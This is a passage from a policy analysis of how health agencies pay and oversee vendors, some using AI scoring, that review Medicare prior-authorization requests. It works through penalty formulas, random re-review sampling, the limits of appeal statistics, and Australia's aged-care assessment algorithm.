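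| Payment for outcomes | Better results on the chosen measure | Everything the measure leaves out | The vendor can change the outcome, and it shows up within the contract |

Suppose a vendor reviews 10,000 requests and can cut the cost of each review from $150 to $100 by hurrying. Hurrying adds $500,000 to its profit under a fixed fee, a fee per review or a share of savings. It adds nothing if the contract reimburses the vendor's costs, because the payment falls with them. Refusing another 100 requests adds nothing under a fixed fee, but adds up to $242,500 under WISeR's formula if each refusal earns $2,425.

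A fee per review gives the vendor a small incentive to refuse requests, because doctors resubmit many refused requests and each resubmission is another paid review. If the vendor is paid $180 for a review that costs it $150, then 100 refusals that lead to 30 resubmissions bring in an extra $900 in profit. The agency can fix this by paying once per request, however often the doctor submits it. The vendor would then bear the cost of a second review when it refuses a request carelessly.

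Medicare's regular claims contractors are an example of the second row. According to Hanson, CMS covers their costs, while the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* describes a fixed annual budget for a defined scope of work. Both can be true if the budget caps the costs CMS will cover. Either way, these contractors earn nothing extra by refusing a claim.

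They also find only some of the errors. They processed more than 1.1 billion claims in fiscal year 2023 but read the medical records for only a small number, according to MedPAC's *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026). CMS estimates that 6.6% of traditional Medicare's payments in fiscal 2025, or $28.8 billion, were improper. Missing or inadequate paperwork accounts for 68% of that amount, so the figure is a poor measure of waste.

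Still, these contractors do reduce spending when CMS asks them to review a service in advance. In 2021 they began prior authorization in hospital outpatient departments nationwide for two procedures that WISeR also covers, implanted spinal nerve stimulators and neck fusions. MedPAC reports that Medicare's payments for the two procedures had fallen 29% by 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed. But the drop weakens the argument that review has an effect only if reviewers get a share of the savings.

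### Paying for patients' health

Medicare is testing payment for outcomes in ACCESS, a ten-year voluntary program that began on July 5, 2026. It pays organizations that help treat chronic conditions with technology such as connected blood pressure cuffs. In its invitation to applicants, CMS explains why it rejected two more familiar methods. Technology makes it cheap to carry out more billable activities, so paying for each one could drive up spending. Sharing savings is complicated because it is hard to calculate how much one organization saved on one condition when a patient is enrolled in several programs.

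CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the terms through 2027. An organization can receive up to $420 for the first year of care for a patient with diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease, and Medicare pays 80% of that. CMS holds back half of Medicare's share until the year ends. The organization receives the full payment if at least 50% of its patients reach every target that applies to them. Below 50%, the payment shrinks in proportion. In an example from the actuarial firm Milliman, an organization with 30% of its patients on target earns 60% of the full payment. The reduction can't exceed half of the full payment, according to JD Supra's *Application Window Opens Soon for CMS ACCESS Model*.

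For an organization with 1,000 such patients, and leaving other deductions aside, the terms work out as follows:

| Patients who reach every target | Medicare's payment |
|---|---|
| 250 or fewer | $168,000 |
| 300 | $201,600 |
| 400 | $268,800 |
| 500 or more | $336,000 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 earns the organization $672, and successes outside that range earn nothing more. CMS set the threshold at 50% partly because patients who drop out count as failures. Counting them this way stops an organization from improving its score by losing touch with patients who are doing badly.

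Other terms are also meant to prevent gaming. A patient who starts with a systolic blood pressure of 160 can count as a success at 145, even though the clinical goal is below 130. This gives an organization less reason to avoid the sickest patients. The payment falls if more than 10% of patients start substitute care elsewhere for the same condition.

The rule on mistaken diagnoses is especially well designed. An organization may enroll a patient who reports having high blood pressure, and later readings may show that the patient doesn't have it. An organization that reports those readings can keep up to two months of payments, while one that hides them has to repay everything. Reporting them therefore costs the organization less, as long as CMS has some chance of discovering hidden readings.

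The outcome measure is still a noisy proxy. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is usually 140 but reads 150 on the day of enrollment. A reading of 135 a year later counts as a 15-point improvement, even if treatment did nothing. An organization can also report success up to 90 days before the year ends (180 days for pain and mental health), and a later relapse doesn't cancel it. If a patient near the target has a 40% chance of meeting it on any given day, they have a 78% chance of meeting it at least once in three independent readings. CMS does collect the later readings for auditing.

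When people try to enroll in ACCESS, CMS may randomly assign a small share of them to a control group to learn whether the program improves on ordinary care, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. The payment formula doesn't include this comparison, so an organization can earn the full amount for improvements that would have happened anyway.

Nobody knows yet how well this works, because the first 12-month care periods end in July 2027. In November 2026 CMS was still sending patients letters to explain the program, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that CMS already plans to add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation in spring 2027.

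Paying by outcome works better for an organization that treats patients than for one that reviews requests. A wrong refusal may harm a patient in ways that take years to appear, and rare harm is hard to detect, as in the back-pain example. A reviewer's contract therefore needs a more direct check on the reviewer's decisions.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that the agency independently re-reviews a random 5% of a vendor's refusals (the next section explains how) and takes back the fee for each one it finds to be wrong. A vendor that refuses care it knows to be necessary will still keep its fee 95% of the time. To remove the gain, the agency has to add a penalty for each wrong refusal it finds:

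penalty > fee × (1 − q) / q

Here q is the chance that the agency finds a given wrong refusal. With a fee of $2,425 and q at 5%, the penalty must exceed $46,075.

| Share of wrong refusals the agency finds | Penalty needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $240,075 |
| 5% | $46,075 |
| 10% | $21,825 |
| 20% | $9,700 |
| 50% | $2,425 |

Auditors also miss some of the wrong refusals they read. If they recognize only four in five, q falls from 5% to 4% and the penalty rises to $58,200.

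Even that only stops the vendor from refusing care it is sure the patient needs, and in most hard cases it is unsure. With a penalty of exactly $46,075, a wrong refusal earns nothing on average and a right one earns $2,425. A vendor that spends $150 on a review and then refuses the care therefore profits on average whenever there is more than a 6% chance that the care is unnecessary. In the earlier example, the public's threshold for refusing care was 75%.

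To move the vendor's threshold to 75%, the penalty has to be much larger. At that threshold, three refusals in four are right, and the vendor's fees for them average $1,819 across all refusals, or $1,669 after the cost of review. Each wrong refusal must therefore lose the vendor $6,675 to cancel this out. But the vendor keeps the fee on 95% of its wrong refusals, which averages $2,304 per wrong refusal, so the penalty has to average $8,979. Since the agency finds only one wrong refusal in 20, it must charge $179,575 for each one it finds.

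A large penalty lets an agency deter bad decisions while checking few of them. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty that is out of proportion to the harm, and $179,575 is about six times the $30,000 of harm in the example. How much a vendor pays also depends on luck, because a vendor that makes 100 wrong refusals could easily have anywhere from one to nine of them in the 5% sample. A small company may go bankrupt instead of paying a run of penalties, or may demand a higher fee at the outset to cover the risk.

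### Applying the error rate to every payment

The agency can instead use extrapolation, which CMS planned for Medicare Advantage audits until the Texas court struck down its rule. Suppose a vendor refuses 10,000 requests and earns $24.25 million. The agency re-reviews a random 500 and finds that 40, or 8%, were wrong. If it takes back only those 40 fees, it recovers $97,000. If it extrapolates and takes back 8% of all the fees, it recovers $1.94 million.

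Under extrapolation, each refusal in the sample stands for 20, so each wrong one costs the vendor 20 fees, or $48,500. That equals the $46,075 penalty plus the returned fee. Extrapolation should be easier to defend, provided that the contract allows it, because it recovers fees that the vendor probably never earned, while the penalty punishes the vendor for one case.

With 40 wrong refusals in a sample of 500, the true rate is probably between 5.6% and 10.4%, so the vendor owes between $1.4 million and $2.5 million. An agency could charge the lower figure to avoid overcharging, but the vendor would then usually keep some fees for wrong refusals. Vendors will also fight hard over individual files when each is worth $48,500. Extrapolation only removes the vendor's gain, so an agency that wants the vendor to use a 75% threshold would have to charge a further $6,675 for every estimated wrong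 refusal, including those outside the sample.

Medicare Advantage shows what happens when audits don't extrapolate from their samples. CMS audited about 200 plan contracts for payment years 2014 and 2015 and identified overpayments of $13.5 million and $11.2 million, according to MedPAC. CMS's latest estimate of improper payments to these plans is $23.7 billion a year. Most of the difference arises because the audits counted only the errors found for sampled members.

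CMS had narrowed its plans before the Texas ruling. In November 2024, it limited the audits for 2018 to two groups: the tenth of each plan's members whose risk scores it expected an audit to reduce most, and members whose diagnoses all came from chart reviews. Auditors should find more errors per file this way. But because CMS chose these members for their likely errors, it couldn't use their error rate to calculate what a plan owes for everyone else.

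### How Medicare rewrote its auditors' contracts

Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors, the firms in Shi's study, saved Medicare money, but hospitals hated the terms on which the firms worked. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires CMS to pay them contingent fees, so CMS could change the conditions attached to the fee but couldn't replace the fee itself.

CMS's *Notice of Award, Contract for Non-MSP Recovery Audit Work* (2005) was an early contract covering California. The auditor earned its fee once Medicare collected the money, and had to return it only if the hospital won at the first level of appeal. Medicare has five levels, so a hospital that lost the first appeal could get its money back at the second while the auditor kept its fee. CMS later required auditors to return the fee if the hospital won at any level, as Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep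 Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says* reported.

That didn't end the complaints. Auditors earned $301.7 million in contingent fees in fiscal 2013, according to RevCycleIntelligence, and the Federation of American Hospitals' *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program* attributes a backlog of appeals to reversed denials. CMS eventually settled 419,000 claims with 2,414 hospitals for $1.78 billion, RTI's *Medicare Billing Audits* reports.

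CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* lists the complaints and a change to answer each. The later 2017 edition gives the dates. From May 2015, an auditor had to be right in at least 95% of the cases an independent contractor checked and lose fewer than 10% of first-level appeals. An auditor that fell short could be limited to reviewing fewer claims. From January 2016, hospitals with few denials received fewer requests for records. From October 31, 2016, auditors received no fee until the second level of appeal was over.

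The delay is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. For a firm that borrows at 10% a year, waiting a year for $2,425 costs about $220. The delay is useful mainly because the agency holds the money while the appeal is undecided, so it doesn't have to recover it from a vendor that has already spent it.

Hospitals overturned 38% of auditors' decisions on hospital claims in 2016, up from 22% in 2015, according to HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018). The delayed fee came too late to affect those figures, and many of the appeals probably concerned older audits. The 10% limit also covered only first-level appeals and excluded denials for missing documents and claims that the hospital corrected during the appeal. An auditor could therefore stay within the limit while hospitals won far more than 10% of their appeals overall.

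RevCycleIntelligence reported that by fiscal 2018 CMS was crediting the changes for the program's good results. The sums have shrunk, from about $474 million recovered in 2016, according to HFMA, to $227.8 million in savings identified in fiscal 2024, according to MedPAC, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing. CMS now also decides which topics auditors may examine, and the current ones are narrow, such as whether a patient received a second hip brace too soon. Such audits are less likely to second-guess a doctor, but they may deter less of the questionable care that Shi studied. No one has separated the effect of the new payment terms from that of the narrower topics.

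CMS's *Statement of Work for the Part A/B Medicare Fee-for-Service Recovery Audit Contractor* (2025) keeps the delayed fee and adds bonuses. Suppose an auditor's basic fee is 15% of what it recovers. Perfect accuracy would raise that to 16%, as would winning every first-level appeal. Reviewing a claim within six months of payment would raise it to 16.5%. CMS wants auditors to review recent claims because those reviews do most to change how hospitals behave, but an auditor gains more from speed than from eliminating its last 5% of errors. Like WISeR's quality multiplier, the accuracy bonus is small compared with the fee. CMS can threaten an auditor's revenue more by withdrawing approval for a whole topic or cutting the number of records the auditor may request.

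### Clauses on thresholds, changes and records

The auditors' contract is also a useful model for clauses on other subjects, though people do most of the work it covers. CMS approves the rules for each kind of review in advance, including the series of questions the reviewer must answer, and can take back fees for decisions outside those rules. Software may normally refuse payment without human review only when the error is certain and covered by a written Medicare policy. Auditors may use AI to help find the right billing code, but a certified coder must decide.

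In a contract for an AI system, the agency should set the threshold itself, and it also has to define the score. Suppose the contract sends every request that scores below 75% to a reviewer, and the vendor retrains the model so that all scores drop by five points. More requests then go to review, even though the threshold hasn't changed. The contract can prevent this by requiring that independent doctors find about three in four of the requests scored at 75% deserve approval.

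The vendor should notify the agency before it changes the model, the treatment of incomplete requests or the wording of letters. Thirty days' notice would usually be enough, with an exception for urgent security repairs. The vendor should also run the old and new versions on the same past cases and give the agency the results. If the versions disagree on 300 cases out of 10,000, doctors can read those 300 to see what the change would do, and the agency can refuse the change.

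None of this works unless the agency can see the records. CMS's auditors must keep a full file on each case that leads to a finding, including a log of phone calls, and produce electronic files within 48 hours. They must enter key dates in a CMS database within two business days or risk losing the fee for that claim. CMS can also inspect the auditors' software and computer systems, even when their staff are not present. For an AI system, the record of each case should include the score, the threshold, the model version, the reviewer's decision and the time the reviewer spent.

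The ownership terms need equal care. The 2005 contract gave CMS the data the auditor produced under it but let the auditor keep business information obtained without federal money. An AI vendor that trained its model before winning the contract could use similar wording to withhold the model from anyone auditing it. The agency needs the right to test the model, even if the vendor owns it.

### Penalties in both directions

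If the contract penalizes only wrong refusals, a vendor on a flat fee can avoid penalties by approving everything. The contract should therefore penalize wrong approvals too, with each penalty in proportion to the harm. In the running example, the harm is $10,000 for a wrong approval and $30,000 for a wrong refusal. If the penalties were equal, the vendor would refuse any request that was more likely than not to be unnecessary.

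Suppose the vendor earns a flat fee, the agency re-reviews 5% of all decisions, and the penalties equal those amounts. If p is the chance that the care is unnecessary, approving a request costs the vendor an average of $500 × p in penalties, and refusing it costs $1,500 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 75%, which is also the public's threshold. If each refusal also takes $50 of a clinician's time, the vendor's threshold rises to 77.5%. Under the share-of-savings fee, roughly the same result required a penalty of $179,575, because most of the penalty offset the reward for refusing.

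The penalties can't be too small, though. Penalties of $1,000 and $3,000 would keep the same proportion, but a $1,000 penalty with a 5% chance of discovery costs the vendor only $50 on average. The clinician's time costs at least that much, so the vendor would have no reason to refuse anything.

The auditors' contract has become somewhat more balanced. In 2005 an auditor earned nothing for finding that Medicare had underpaid a hospital, but now it earns a fee for that too. Before denying a claim because documents are missing, an auditor must now contact the hospital at least once more and allow at least one extension. A similar rule in WISeR would prevent some refusals of necessary care over a missing note.

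### An end date

A contract should end on a fixed date unless the agency decides to renew it, so that someone has to look at the evidence before it continues. The last months need their own terms, because a vendor that doesn't expect renewal has less to lose. Under the 2005 contract, CMS paid no fees after the three years ended, which gave the auditor a reason to hurry collections near the end and little reason to help with appeals afterward. The current contract includes a closing period for appeals and final accounts. ACCESS will accept no new patients in its last year. An agency that pays contingent fees can hold back part of them until the last appeals are over.

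### What official templates leave out

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies on buying AI, M-25-22, covers rights over government data, dependence on a single vendor, testing and monitoring, and notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The European Union's model clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in March 2025, require vendors of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and submit to audits. Both documents support much of what an agency needs on records and access.

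Neither helps much with setting the fee. The American memorandum encourages agencies to buy on the basis of performance, but doesn't explain how to tell whether a performance measure will reward the wrong decisions. The European clauses omit payment and liability because their drafters meant buyers to attach them to a contract that already covers both. Procurement guidance may not apply to WISeR's vendors anyway, because they applied to join a payment experiment rather than bidding for an ordinary contract.

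## Measuring wrong decisions after launch

A penalty for wrong decisions works only if the agency finds them. A vendor's database records how many requests the software refused, but not which refusals were mistakes. An agency can look for mistakes through the staff who check the software, appeals, and fresh reviews of a random sample. Each method covers different cases, and someone who gave up before getting a decision may appear in none of them.

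### What reviewers catch

Many programs require a person to check the software's recommendation before it takes effect, as WISeR does for refusals. If reviewers nearly always agree with the software, the software may be very good or the reviewers may be missing its errors. Suppose software recommends 1,000 refusals and reviewers overrule 26, an agreement rate of 97.4%. The software may have been wrong 26 times, with reviewers catching every error, or 130 times, with reviewers catching one error in five.

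Earlier evidence gives little reason to assume that reviewers catch most errors. Judges responded to risk estimates differently for affluent and poor defendants, and doctors in the care-management program did very little to correct the tool's errors.

Neither study involved people who review insurance requests, so an agency should test its own reviewers. It can slip old or invented files into their caseload, each with a displayed recommendation that contradicts the decision independent doctors agreed was right. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 such errors, their estimated detection rate is 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

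The agency can also hide the recommendation in a random share of live cases. Suppose reviewers refuse 20% of 2,000 requests when they can't see the recommendation and 26% of another 2,000 when they can. Showing the recommendation then causes about six extra refusals per 100 requests, give or take three. Independent doctors would have to read a sample of cases from both groups to judge whether the extra refusals were right.

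Both tests can show how much time a review needs. A reviewer with 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If the same reviewer catches far more planted errors with 40 files a day, the agency has evidence for limiting workloads.

### Reviewers who cannot overrule the software

Australia's Support at Home program funds care for older people who live at home. An assessor visits or phones the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, according to HelloCare (2025), and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority. The government says the tool is a set of rules, not AI, but it raises the same question of what a human reviewer may change.

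The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate hearing was told the decision to remove assessors' power to override the tool came before the 2024–25 budget. Yet HelloCare found that a May 2025 guide for assessors still allowed them to adjust the result. The rule changed in practice on November 1, 2025, when a new aged-care law took effect. In talking points included in *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organizations that assessors must accept the tool's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override it to recommend some short-term programs or residential care, and the department planned to monitor whether they overrode it for other reasons.

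The department argued that people with similar needs should get similar funding. That is a reasonable concern, since assessors may disagree and a persistent family may persuade one of them to be generous. But consistent funding can still be inadequate, and an algorithm can make the same mistake for everyone with a particular condition.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) describes a possible mistake of this kind. The algorithm considers physical independence first, so it may treat a person with dementia as independent because they can physically shower, even if they can't do so safely without supervision. The Inspector-General also criticizes the reliance on phone assessments, because the assessor can't see how the person manages at home. An override would help little if the assessor didn't know about the problem.

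The tool's early data had a gap in the same area. Taylor Fry consultants reviewed data from the department's pilot, which began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. They found that assessors had seldom used the tests of cognition in the first half of the pilot. The documents don't establish that this affected the final algorithm. The consultants also said it was prudent to run a classification system for a period without using it to determine funding. They did not examine whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker.

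Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials disclosed in 2026 that the algorithm had not been audited. The government responded in June by giving people with motor neurone disease urgent priority. On July 2, the Senate passed a bill to return decisions about support levels to human assessors, and the minister announced that assessment organizations would be able to refer difficult cases to the head of the department.

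The department also began letting assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts called this a "workaround". Editing helps when an answer was wrong, but if the answers were right and the result was wrong, an assessor can get a suitable result only by replacing a true answer with a false one. The person may then receive enough care, but the algorithm will look accurate, and anyone who uses the records to improve it will learn from false data. An override with a written reason would keep the original answers and show the department where its staff disagree with the algorithm.

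The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, argued in *What if the computer is wrong* (2025), a report on one man's visa case, that agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. On October 26, 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care tool unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors still had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions. The department cited its pilot and more than 200,000 later assessments as evidence that the tool had been tested, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

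The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, and nobody has published an error rate. The case for an override therefore rests on individual accounts, the tool's design and the lack of testing.

A Senate committee called in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides. Yesil (2026) rightly notes in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that an override would not fix the scoring itself. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

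### What appeals leave out

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The 2023 figures in AHA's *KFF* (2025) were almost the same, at 11.7% and 81.7%.

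It is tempting to conclude that four in five refusals are wrong. But for every 1,000 refusals in 2024, the appeals looked like this:

| What happened to the refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | 22 |
| Never appealed | 885 |

The error rate was between 9.3%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and 97.8%, if every one was wrong. The 2023 figures give a range of 9.6% to 97.9%. Appeals can't narrow either range, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which would make the overturn rate higher than the overall error rate. But a patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may not know how.

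An overturn rate of about 80% among appealed refusals is compatible with a much lower error rate among all refusals. Suppose 130 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, an error rate of 13%. If 93 of those patients appealed and won, while 22 of the 870 patients who were correctly refused appealed and lost, the overturn rate would be 81%.

Even the range of 9.3% to 97.8% assumes that every appeal reached the right answer. These appeals go first to the insurer that made the original decision, which may uphold its own mistake. A reversal may also follow a decision that was correct on the file the reviewer had, even though the patient needed the care all along. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Better reviewers would not prevent these cases, but a phone call to the clinic might, so an agency should count them separately.

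Comparisons between insurers are equally unreliable. At Kaiser, patients or doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals, so about eight in 1,000 refusals were reversed. At CVS, they appealed 19.9%, and California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that more than 90% of appeals succeeded. At least 179 in 1,000 refusals were therefore reversed. CVS may have made more mistakes, or its members may have found it easier to appeal. If an agency penalized plans for each reversal, a plan could improve its record by making appeals harder.

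A service with a higher overturn rate can have a smaller share of its refusals reversed. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded, compared with 26.3% of appeals over ambulance rides. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment refusals and 19.6% of ambulance refusals. As a result, about ten of every 1,000 equipment refusals were reversed, compared with about 52 of every 1,000 ambulance refusals.

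In Australia's aged-care figures, the share of decisions changed on review depends heavily on which cases are counted. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that people made 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions after November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June, the department had closed 606 of them. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, so it changed or set aside 59% of those 224 decisions, but 22% if all closed requests are counted. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Some people may have withdrawn because they got the funding another way, and others because they were exhausted or had moved into a nursing home.

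Appeals are still worth reading closely. If reversals for one service double in a month, a new software version or an outdated guideline may be responsible. Medicare Advantage insurers had to begin publishing their refusal, appeal and overturn rates in March 2026, but the data CMS has collected so far aren't broken down by service. CMS is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

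### Re-reviewing a random sample

To find the error rate, the agency can take a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, and have independent clinicians decide them again. If 26 of 200 refusals are wrong, the estimated rate is 13%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 200) = 0.047

or about 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8% and 18%. For 1,000 refusals, that means 80 to 180 mistakes, a far narrower range than the 93 to 978 that the appeals allowed.

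The precision depends almost entirely on the number of cases reviewed. A sample of 200 is nearly as informative about four million refusals as about 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases:

| Refusals reviewed | Margin of error at a 13% rate | Cost at $150 a review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.7 points | $30,000 |
| 800 | 2.3 points | $120,000 |
| 3,200 | 1.2 points | $480,000 |

An agency needs more cases to detect drift than to make a rough estimate. If samples of 200 show a 13% error rate one quarter and 18% the next, the rise could easily be chance. With 800 cases each quarter, the same rise would be hard to explain by chance.

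The agency should draw the sample itself from a complete log of decisions, because a vendor that chooses the files can leave out unfavorable ones. The clinicians shouldn't see the original decision, the score or the software's explanation, or they may be influenced in the same way as the vendor's reviewers. Including approvals in the sample prevents them from guessing that every file was a refusal.

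It also helps to have the clinician review each case twice, first using only the file the vendor had and then using the patient's full medical record. A refusal that looks wrong both times is probably the vendor's mistake. One that looks right on the file but wrong on the full record points to missing paperwork, or to a form that had no field for the relevant fact.

Clinicians make mistakes too, and these matter most when errors are rare. Suppose they miss one in five wrong refusals and mistakenly object to 5% of the correct ones. If the true error rate is t, the rate they report is

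0.80 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

A reported rate of 13% would then mean a true rate of 10.7%. If the vendor made no mistakes, the clinicians would still report a rate of 5%. Having two clinicians read each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces this problem and shows how often they disagree. If they disagree on a third of the files, the coverage rules may be too vague to apply consistently.

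### The inspector general's sample

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used this method in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, published in April 2022. Investigators randomly sampled 250 prior authorization requests and 250 payments that 15 of the largest insurers refused in the first week of June 2019. After they excluded ineligible cases, 247 requests and 183 payments remained, according to a legal summary co-written by Pandya. Coding experts read every case file, and physicians examined the medical records for some.

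The investigators found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have covered the care. The margin of error would be about 4 points for a simple random sample of that size, but this sample was stratified, which changes the calculation somewhat. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* gives a projected total of 1,631 such requests among the nearly 12,300 refused that week, which would amount to nearly 85,000 a year if every week were the same.

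Appeals alone would have given a much less precise estimate of the error rate than the sample did. In 2019, according to KFF, patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. From these figures alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from about 6%, if every unappealed refusal was correct, to 99%, if every one was wrong. Insurers reversed only about 3% of the prior authorization refusals in the study, according to Advisory Board (2022). Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, roughly three in four of the wrong refusals would have remained in place.

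The case files also showed what caused the wrong refusals. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria that went beyond Medicare's rules. Others said requests lacked documents when investigators found the existing records sufficient, as RISE Health's *OIG report on prior authorizations raises concerns about MA beneficiary access* explains. Among refused payments, 18% met the rules, and most of those errors came from people processing claims by hand, which an agency would have missed if it blamed software for every wrong refusal.

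The 13% figure may not describe Medicare Advantage today. A federal rule that applied from 2024 clarified that insurers must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which should have reduced one cause of wrong decisions. But the Senate investigation found sharp increases in refusals of post-acute care at UnitedHealthcare after 2019, and LeadingAge reports that the inspector general has since found continuing barriers to it. Taking a new sample every year with the 2019 method would show whether the error rate was rising or falling.

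### Wrong approvals

The inspector general sampled only refusals, so its sample can't be used to estimate how much an insurer spends on unnecessary care. An agency needs a separate sample of approvals, especially if software grants some without human review. Suppose a vendor refuses 2,000 requests and approves 8,000, and independent clinicians review 200 of each. The harm per mistake below comes from the running example.

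| | Refusals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong in the sample of 200 | 26 (13%) | 10 (5%) |
| Estimated wrong decisions | 260 | 400 |
| Harm per wrong decision | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Estimated total harm | $7.8 million | $4 million |

Approvals have the lower error rate but account for more of the mistakes, while wrong refusals do more harm. An official who saw only the error rates, or only the number of mistakes, would miss part of this. The estimates are also rough. The margin of error for approvals is about 3 points, so the number of wrong approvals could be between about 160 and 640.

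Approvals can also make a plan's refusal rate look low. A plan that requires prior authorization for many routine services will approve most of those requests, and each approval lowers the percentage refused. KFF's figures for 2024 allow a comparison per member instead:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Share refused | Refusals per 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 128 |
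| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 128 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 126 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 357 |

UnitedHealth's refusal rate was three times Elevance's, but members of the two insurers received about the same number of refusals. Elevance's members also needed three times as many approvals, each of which took someone's time.

### People who never get a decision

Random re-review starts from a list of decisions, so it leaves out people who withdrew a request or never made one. Suppose 1,000 patients qualify for a treatment under a program's rules. The numbers in this example are invented, except that the share of refusals appealed and reversed roughly matches that in Medicare Advantage.

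| What happened | Patients | How an agency could find them |
|---|---|---|
| The request was approved | 720 | The vendor's records |
| The request was refused, then approved on appeal | 7 | Appeal statistics |
| The request was refused and stayed refused | 73 | Random re-review of refusals |
| The patient or clinic abandoned the request | 50 | Calls to a random sample of patients and clinics |
| Nobody made a request | 150 | Health records of everyone with the condition |

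Here, 273 patients who qualified went without the treatment, and a perfect re-review of every refusal would find only 73 of them. The vendor's records could help the agency find another 50 if the vendor keeps incomplete and withdrawn requests. A caller could ask these patients why the request stopped and whether they got treatment some other way. Those who don't answer may be the sickest, so the agency should also check their later hospital and death records.

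The last 150 don't appear in the vendor's records, so the agency has to start from a list of people with the condition, as the ambulance evaluation did, and look for places or groups with unusually few requests. Clinicians can then read a sample of medical records to judge who would have qualified. A low number of requests doesn't prove that people missed out, because doctors in one area may have stopped ordering a treatment that does little good.

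Governments often lack this information. The Inspector-General reports that Australia's national auditor found the health department had no method for measuring unmet demand in the Commonwealth Home Support Program, which provides entry-level care to more than 860,000 older people. She has also heard of people withdrawing from Support at Home services because they couldn't afford the fees.

The error rate doesn't cover everyone on a waiting list. At the end of March 2026, Australia had 98,606 open referrals for aged-care assessment, and 100,191 people had been assessed and were waiting for an ongoing place in Support at Home. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. If someone moves into a nursing home after waiting eight months, the program has failed to keep them at home, even if every decision about their home care was correct.

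## Correcting or stopping a system that has drifted

Officials in charge of two welfare systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, had evidence of serious errors for months or years while the systems kept sending demands for money. Managers of a running program have many reasons to explain away bad results, so an agency should decide before launch which results will require a change and who will make it.

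### Two measures in one report

A quarterly report should show the proxy next to a direct measure of the public objective. In this invented example, a program refuses some treatment requests, and independent clinicians re-review a random sample of 800 refusals each quarter. The proxy is recorded savings, at $10,000 per refusal. The direct measure is net benefit, which, as in the earlier examples, counts a gain of $10,000 for each correct refusal and a loss of $30,000 for each wrong one.

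| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,700 | 3,200 |
| Recorded savings | $20 million | $23 million | $27 million | $32 million |
| Wrong refusals in the sample | 72 (9%) | 96 (12%) | 120 (15%) | 144 (18%) |
| Estimated wrong refusals | 180 | 276 | 405 | 576 |
| Net benefit | $12.8 million | $12.0 million | $10.8 million | $9.0 million |

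From the first quarter to the fourth, recorded savings rose by 60% while the net benefit fell by 30%. The program made 1,200 more refusals in the fourth quarter than in the first, and about 396 of the additional ones were wrong. The additional refusals saved $8.0 million but did $11.9 million of harm. Fourth-quarter refusals as a whole still did more good than harm on average, which could tempt an official to leave the system alone.

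The agency could set these triggers in advance:

| Result of the quarterly sample | Action |
|---|---|
| Estimated error rate above 10% | Staff find the cause within 30 days |
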